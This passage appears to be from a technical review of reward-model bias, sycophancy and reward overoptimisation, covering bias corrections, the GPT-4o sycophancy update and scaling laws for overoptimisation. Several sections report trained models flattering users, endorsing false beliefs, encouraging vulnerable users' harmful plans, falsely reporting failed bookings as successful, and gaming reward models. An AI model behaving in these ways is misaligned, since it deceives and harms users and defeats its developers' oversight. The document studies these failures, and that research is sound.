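In the proof, the learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. The set of outputs is fixed, but the starting model varies. The correction raises average quality by 0.5β if length and quality have a covariance of −0.5 in the starting model's outputs, and lowers it by the same amount if the covariance is +0.5. The change in confidence likewise depends on the covariance between length and confidence.

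The proof requires the fixed set to come from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who samples from the starting model can estimate the effect by giving each output its exponential weight, but the estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, when the policy concentrates on outputs that rarely appear in the sample.

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the optimised policies instead:

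- Optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, using best-of-N or a short training run, and repeat this with at least two different kinds of starting model.
- Compare the policies' true quality, and also features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them raises quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful.
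- Report the spread of scores before and after correction, because shrinking all scores has the same effect as lowering β.

In one Skywork model, the hedging correction cut the average score gap between good and bad outputs from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by only 0.1 percentage points. At the same β, optimisation against the corrected scores would be roughly a quarter as strong, and most biases would spread less for that reason alone.

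A correction for length bias can look effective across many prompts but fail to help when a reward model selects among outputs for the same prompt. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve of score against length and subtract it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to the same five reward models and to outputs from a wide range of prompts. When they pooled all prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only outputs for the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, accuracy at N = 64 fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

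The correction from Fein and colleagues did better, reducing the within-prompt correlation to 0.04 and raising accuracy on mathematics to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, and on general prompts the corrected AllenAI-Llama-8B selected worse outputs than the original. Fein and Lamparth lead both papers, so the comparison was not independent, and they did not tune the rival method for each reward model.

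Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published corrections. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve raised the policy's quality, but the papers describing them did not report enough about side effects. The other thirteen were published without any measurement of the policy's quality. By the researchers' standard, none of the 30 had been shown to remove a bias rather than replace it with another.

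Under that strict standard, any change in another non-quality feature is a side effect, even a welcome one. In the proof's example of substitution, confidence falls. A developer who only wants better outputs could accept good evidence that true quality rose. Claiming that a bias "has been fixed" also requires evidence from optimised policies about what else changed. The corrections from Fein and colleagues don't yet meet this test either. They reduce several biases in the reward model, but the follow-up under best-of-N covered only the length correction and did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

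Even the full test covers only features that someone thinks to measure. Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Skywork-Llama-8B's scores with the verdicts of a leading AI judge on rewrites of the same length. Of the 17 features tested, 10 raised the reward model's scores but made the judge's verdicts less favourable. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words.

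## Agreement with the user as a measured case

Researchers have traced sycophancy further than any other bias, from raters' choices through reward models to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Shapira and colleagues define it narrowly as agreement with a false belief revealed in the prompt, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. Other researchers also include flattery and unearned approval of a user's actions, which are harder to check against facts.

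### Agreement in the ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters preferred agreement in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two outputs in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, writing quality and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

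Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which output raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small, and with everything else equal, no single feature raised an output's chance of being preferred much above 56%. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so an output that endorses a user's false belief gains from agreeing but loses from being untrue.

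Optimisation can magnify even a slight preference. A 56% chance of winning a comparison corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. If 30% of the starting model's outputs agree with the user, and agreement is the only difference that affects the score, their share rises to 35% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 5.

The regression can't establish that raters chose outputs for agreeing with the user, since agreement may correlate with a feature GPT-4 did not label. To gauge how much this might matter, Sharma and colleagues left out the other features one at a time, and agreement always remained among the strongest predictors.

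### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user states one misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user with two kinds of truthful reply. One was a bare contradiction, such as "That seems wrong to me." The other explained why the user was wrong.

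The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored sycophantic replies, which agreed with a user's misconception, above replies that only contradicted it 95% of the time. It usually scored replies that corrected the misconception and explained why above the sycophantic ones, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

These figures come from a deliberately difficult test. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 replies for each misconception, and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. The corrections were not selected this way. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a full paragraph with a single sentence, so it partly reflects a preference for detail. The test shows what might happen if a policy became very good at defending falsehoods, not how often the reward model would prefer an ordinary sycophantic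 reply.

Crowdworkers then chose between the sycophantic replies and the explained corrections. Five people judged each pair, and none were allowed to look anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. None of them had written the prompt or claimed to hold the belief, so they had no personal reason to favour agreement. Persuasive writing about unfamiliar subjects better explains their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the 266 statements may be true.

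### Mixed results from optimisation

Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy as they optimised against the Claude 2 reward model. Feedback sycophancy means praising an argument more when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to match the user's guess. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports that answer sycophancy and mimicry fell under best-of-N sampling from a version of Claude 1.3, with N up to 32. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose. In an older 52-billion-parameter model trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

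Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to it. The researchers reason that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it during reinforcement learning, but the sycophancy remained.

They also scored the same outputs after adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for honesty and the assistant agrees. The reward model then selected less sycophantic outputs. It could therefore distinguish the outputs to some extent, but gave the difference too little weight without the request.

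A final test used replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always chose a truthful reply when one was available would have returned a sycophantic reply only 25% of the time. On about half of these misconceptions, the reward model therefore scored a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one. Selecting with the reward model still produced less sycophancy than choosing a reply at random.

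### Reward gaps, prompt by prompt

The covariance rule could explain such mixed results, because under it optimisation can increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others. Shapira and colleagues tested this using questions from the dataset that Sharma and colleagues built. In some prompts the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure", and in others the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

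For each prompt, researchers generated 64 outputs that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored all 128 with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing outputs had a higher mean score than the correcting ones. This share was similar across the three model sizes and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

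The researchers produced the two groups of outputs by instructing the model either to support the user's view and never admit that the view might be wrong, or to put accuracy first. The agreeing outputs may therefore have sounded more confident or encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Since reward models tend to penalise hedging, part of the gap may come from tone.

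Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one of the paper's templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts count towards the 30% to 40%, some of the positive gaps come from rewarding proper agreement. In another prompt, the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Some link between the gap and the effect of selection was likely, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and select the outputs. But the gap was measured on outputs written to instruction, and it still predicted how selection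 would change another model's ordinary outputs.

They also compared this Llama model with a public version trained further by PPO, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the reward as the cause.

Overall sycophancy can rise even if the gap is negative on most prompts. Suppose the gap is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the other 65%, and the starting model agrees with the user 50% of the time on the first group and 5% of the time on the second. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the first group and 0.0475 for the second, so under weak optimisation the increase in agreement on the first group outweighs the decrease on the second by almost three to one. Something similar could happen in practice if the starting model and the reward model are uncertain about the same questions.

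### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any output that agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ and m₀ again be the average weights of outputs with and without the trait, which here is agreement. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing output by e^(−βλ). Agreement therefore stays exactly as common as in the starting model if e^(−βλ) m₁ = m₀, which gives

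λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁ / m₀)).

The correction subtracts the same penalty, λ, from the reward of every output that agrees with a false belief, so the ranking among agreeing outputs and the ranking among the others stay the same. If optimisation would already make agreement rarer, λ is zero. According to Theorem 6 in the paper, of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that uncorrected training would produce.

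The right penalty depends on β. If the wrong outputs in the earlier example with normally distributed scores are the ones that agree with the user, the formula gives λ = 3β/8 − 1/2, or zero if that is negative. No penalty is necessary up to β = 4/3, but λ should be 0.25 at β = 2 and 0.63 at β = 3. A penalty chosen for a short training run would therefore be too small for a longer one.

Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. The single penalty keeps average agreement at its starting level, although agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Neither version removes sycophancy that existed before optimisation.

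Both versions of the penalty require a way to tell when the user's belief is false and when an output endorses it. Anyone who could reliably identify false beliefs would already have much of the information that raters lack. Without that information, the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. Endorsement is also hard to detect, because an output can support a claim merely by leaving out the objections. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained model, or a linear classifier that reads a model's activations. They warn that a policy trained against any such detector may learn to exploit its errors.

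Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty. As evidence that the approach can work, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and used best-of-N to select outputs, and sycophancy fell. But best-of-N does not train the policy, so the experiment could not show whether a policy would learn new ways to evade the measure. It is also unknown whether the penalty Shapira and colleagues calculated would preserve more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

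### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

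The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

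A signal that looks useful by itself can reverse the direction of training when a developer adds it to others, even if the others don't change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agreeable outputs score 0.5 points lower than others on the primary signal and 1 point higher on the thumbs signal. If the total reward is a weighted average, with weight w on thumbs, the reward for agreeable outputs minus the reward for others is −0.5 + 1.5w. Agreeable outputs therefore receive the higher reward once w exceeds one third.

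OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run without the thumbs signal. The case is therefore good evidence that a widely used model became more sycophantic after its training changed, but weaker evidence of how much each change contributed.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had shown no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. The release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

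The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to approve of agreement, a model trained on their approval will also look better in a test that measures approval.

In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its remedies included changes to training and to the system prompt to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the later post, OpenAI said it would also change how it approves releases by adding sycophancy tests, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In some cases, it would also invite volunteers to try a model before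 release.

### Users and paid annotators

Annotators usually judge replies to someone else's prompt, following instructions and often comparing two outputs. A user who presses a thumbs button is rating a single reply in their own conversation, and may be hoping for a particular answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback produces more sycophancy when it comes from the person who wrote the prompt, as most user feedback does.

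User feedback also lets a policy treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages may reveal what that user will reward.

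The exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF. So the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in that dataset came from people rating replies to their own messages, while their test on misconceptions used independent raters. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison of them to test the conjecture.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from users simulated by another language model. They used repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from positive or negative ratings of single replies rather than comparisons between pairs. In one setting, users discussed harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported those plans. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The other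 two involved political questions and advice about a risky decision.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting, although the starting model had been safety-trained and rarely behaved this way. The trained model encouraged drug use and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Training Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, produced a similar increase in problematic behaviour.

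In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the first setting were vulnerable. These users rewarded support for harmful plans, while the rest preferred sound advice. The policy learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful plans and to treat the other users properly. The vulnerable users' background information hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not require those particular hints.

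A small minority of users can change how a policy responds to them if their prompts reveal who they are. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement gets one point more reward than sound advice from them and one point less from everyone else. If the policy can't tell the two groups apart, the average gap is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training makes encouragement rarer. If the prompt reveals the user's group, the gap is +1 on vulnerable users' prompts, and encouragement becomes more common there and rarer everywhere else.

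Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect with general tests. Even when all users were vulnerable, training often left scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged. When only 2% were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the starting model's. Adding ordinary safety data during training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the total.

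Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy switched from lying about bookings to another form of deception, trying to talk users out of travelling. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

These experiments show what a policy can learn from such feedback, but they don't measure how many real users give it. The researchers specified how the simulated users would react and chose settings where they expected trouble. They acknowledge that the feedback isn't typical, but argue that their results matter if even a few people respond this way.

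### How people rate validation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often eleven chatbots endorsed what a user had done, then studied real people's reactions. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In one example, which The Decoder quotes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and criticised the park for not providing bins.

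The eleven models include GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which are old by late 2026, so the 51% may not hold for current chatbots.

In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, participants received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In two, they imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

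| Effect of endorsement, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflicts | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply (7-point scale) | 0.64 to 0.90 points higher | 0.46 points higher |

Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. Neither changing the reply's tone nor telling participants that a person had written it significantly altered its effect on their judgment.

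The imagined conflicts are the clearest evidence that people can rate worse advice higher, at least if the Reddit verdicts were right. In participants' own conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so siding with them may sometimes have been correct. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference in ratings may arise because people dislike criticism rather than because they like praise.

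Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic. Their participants' ratings support part of that explanation, because a reward based on those ratings would favour replies that endorse the user. But they did not fit a reward model, train a policy, or compare participants' ratings with those of independent annotators. The chatbots' behaviour could also come from earlier training, where Sharma and colleagues had already found some sycophancy. Researchers could test whether users' ratings favour sycophancy more than annotators' ratings do by showing both groups the same replies and training a reward model on each set of ratings.

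## What happens when optimisation goes too far

Sycophancy is one of many forms of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the reward used in training while the true quality of its outputs stays the same or falls. Early in training, the learned reward and true quality often rise together. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the learned reward keeps rising but true quality falls.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked when a pair of reward functions is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the condition as very restrictive, since the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order, apart from trivial cases. A reward model fitted to a limited number of human choices is unlikely to meet that standard, so developers need to know how far they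 can optimise before quality falls.

### Locating the peak

Collecting enough human ratings to track true quality throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the smaller models.

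The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and setting the starting gold score to zero, the researchers fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger b means an earlier peak. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b). With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-N reaches this at about N = 147.

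| N | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, sixteen outputs give 90% of the possible gain. After its peak, the gold score declines slowly and would not return to its starting level until N reached about 24 million.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small error in a or b can change the estimated peak substantially. With a = 1, raising b from 0.25 to 0.3 moves the peak from d ≈ 20 to d ≈ 10.

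Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

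The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy rose less than that of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

### Penalties and early stopping

The training objective already includes a defence against over-optimisation, the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score level off earlier in training, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher than without it. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

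KL divergence is also a poor guide to when different methods will overoptimise. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N before its gold score peaked, so a KL limit that suits one method may be far too tight or too loose for the other.

To decide when to stop optimising, developers need a separate measure of quality or a curve fitted to earlier runs, because the learned reward keeps rising after quality peaks. Quality peaked at similar points for the two policy sizes, which suggests that a small policy could help locate the stopping point for a larger one, but two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

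### Why large errors matter

Random error in the reward model does not by itself explain why quality falls. If the learned reward is true quality plus an independent error, with both normally distributed around zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2, half their score, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the falls in quality they observed need another explanation. They attribute them mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

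The probability of very large errors also matters. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an output that scores 10 might be good, with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or average, with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If errors have the same normal distribution as quality, the first explanation is about 70 billion times more likely, because two deviations of 5 are far more probable than one of 10.

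With heavy-tailed errors, a high score is more likely to come from an average output than from a good one. If the probability of an error falls with the fourth power of its size, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a quality of 0. An output with a quality of 0 and an error of 10 is therefore about 17,000 times likelier than one with a quality of 5 and an error of 5.

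The proof by Kwa and colleagues that the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed relies on the same imbalance. If the errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores can return average quality to its starting level but cannot push it lower. Average quality can fall below that level only if the errors favour worse outputs.

To catch such isolated errors, developers train an ensemble of several reward models and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. If each of three models gives an absurdly high score to one bad output in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all three will overrate only one bad output in a million. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce the harm from overoptimisation. But the title of the second paper includes the qualification that ensembles "mitigate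 but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same comparisons can also share errors, such as failing to penalise a flaw that raters consistently missed.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO still overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones.

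With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. When the KL penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model started getting worse almost immediately.

DPO does not control the probability of outputs outside its dataset. Its loss can fall even while the chosen and rejected outputs both become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses proportionally more. The lost probability must then go to other outputs, which raters may never have compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries were better when the probability of chosen outputs fell somewhat, but worse when it fell further.

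IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

Early stopping is difficult here too. The training loss had little relation to the win rate. Among models of the same size, the policy's accuracy at predicting raters' choices also had little relation to it. A length penalty did not prevent the decline.

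The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-N formula. The results are good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't establish which formula describes this pattern.

### How many comparisons are enough

More comparisons should make a reward model safer to optimise against, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain in average true quality, for a simplified case in which the qualities of different outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

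gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that any given output is a possible answer to the prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are possible answers to a given prompt. The comparisons don't measure the quality of any other outputs, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n normal values grows only with the square root of log n. Moving further from the starting model therefore helps only while K is below roughly log(pM), and ten times as many comparisons raise that threshold by just 2.3.

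A test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The result recorded for each smaller model was the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation across ten combinations of model size, label noise and selection method. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

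The diminishing returns are clearer than the exact formula. Curves based on log M and √(log M) fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger ones trained on noiseless labels. The experiments used no human preferences and trained no policies.

The theorem limits how far quality can rise but does not imply that it will fall. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the proof uses an ideal reward model, which scores each output at its expected true quality given the comparisons. With this model, average learned reward equals average true quality under any policy, so overoptimisation cannot occur. An output gets an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. Real reward models can give such outputs extreme scores, and optimisation then favours the ones with high scores.

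### Fresh comparisons

If the policy has moved beyond the outputs that the reward model was trained on, developers can collect comparisons of its new outputs and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of doing this in k equal rounds. They assumed that a and b stay the same and that the distances d add up across rounds, which gives

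gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run to d = 8 ends with a gold score of −0.3, slightly worse than the starting model. Four rounds of d = 2 each would reach 5.2. This is a projection from the fitted curve, not an experimental result. It must fail when the number of rounds, k, is large, because it would otherwise imply unlimited improvement. It also assumes that the new labels are correct, so it leaves out flaws that raters keep missing.

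### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to correct the reward during training. One of their reward models predicted which counselling replies clinical psychologists would prefer, and another predicted which short stories people would prefer. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy against each.

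Without penalties, the learned reward kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

In a method called Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent outputs and their rewards every five training steps. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one new penalty to a list each time. A second language model checks every output against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when the policy no longer triggers it.

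| Benchmark score | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, end of training | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, end of training | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties worked better than perfect early stopping would have, because even at the end of training the penalised policies scored higher than the best checkpoints of the policies trained without penalties. The penalised policies' scores still fell slightly after their peak, so the method reduced overoptimisation but may not have removed it.

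The improvement in counselling was partly stylistic. Late in training, the penalties added the most, 1.14 points, in the category for sounding natural and avoiding formulaic phrases, and only 0.19 points for clinical accuracy and competence. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the main counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage remained when a different language model was the judge.

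Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model would solve the problem. They added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones, each containing one output that triggered a penalty and one that didn't. The new reward model was barely more accurate on the test set (78.6%, compared with 78.5%), and the policy learned to exploit it too, mostly in different ways.

No person judged the new pairs, so this did not test fresh human comparisons. Every winner was an output that the original reward model scored highly, so the new data could have passed on that model's remaining errors.

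The method can penalise a behaviour only after it appears, and only if the language model that proposes penalties recognises it as undesirable. Repeated openings are easy to recognise, but the model would miss a convincing false statement that it couldn't check.

### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether more accurate models also train better policies. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and wrote a verdict. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, while "Answer-Only" judges gave just the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard.

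Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size tested. But policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. Training used an online version of DPO, which draws new outputs throughout training, and quality was measured by an Elo rating based on the gold judge's verdicts. The peak was 126 points higher on average with Answer-Only judges, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

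Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. One Thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. In another run with a Thinking judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 steps, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

A possible explanation is that the accuracy test used stories written by people, while training depends on verdicts on the policy's own stories, which change as it learns. Two judges with the same overall accuracy can also make mistakes on different pairs and so push the policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues did not measure how much either effect contributed.

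The result doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse at training policies. The Answer-Only judges learned by imitating gold verdicts and the Thinking judges by reinforcement learning, so the training method could explain the difference. The gold judge was itself an Answer-Only model from the same family, and may have shared the Answer-Only judges' preferences. When a different language model compared the resulting stories, it picked those from Answer-Only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a difference.

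In the same study, weakening the KL penalty fifty-fold raised the policy's peak gold rating from under 400 to more than 1,100. A strong penalty can prevent overoptimisation by blocking most of the available improvement.

### When the measure of quality is also a model

In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the Answer-Only policy's stories began with the same line when its gold rating peaked. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect that the same opening appears across hundreds of prompts, so a policy can have a high gold rating despite an obvious fault.

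All these experiments use a model to estimate true quality. Gao, Aouad, Raychev and their colleagues used large reward models or judges, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, and Baldo and colleagues used benchmarks scored by language models. These models make it possible to estimate quality thousands of times, but they have their own biases.

In the original experiment, the gold model had learned from human ratings, so its score predicted approval. If it had picked up a bias towards assertive wording from the raters, a policy that became more assertive would appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second source of overoptimisation, the gap between people's labels and what they really want. True quality may therefore start to fall before the gold model's score peaks.

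### Models that reason about the grader

Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought the models of 2022 could not do. Later models sometimes reason explicitly about how they will be scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

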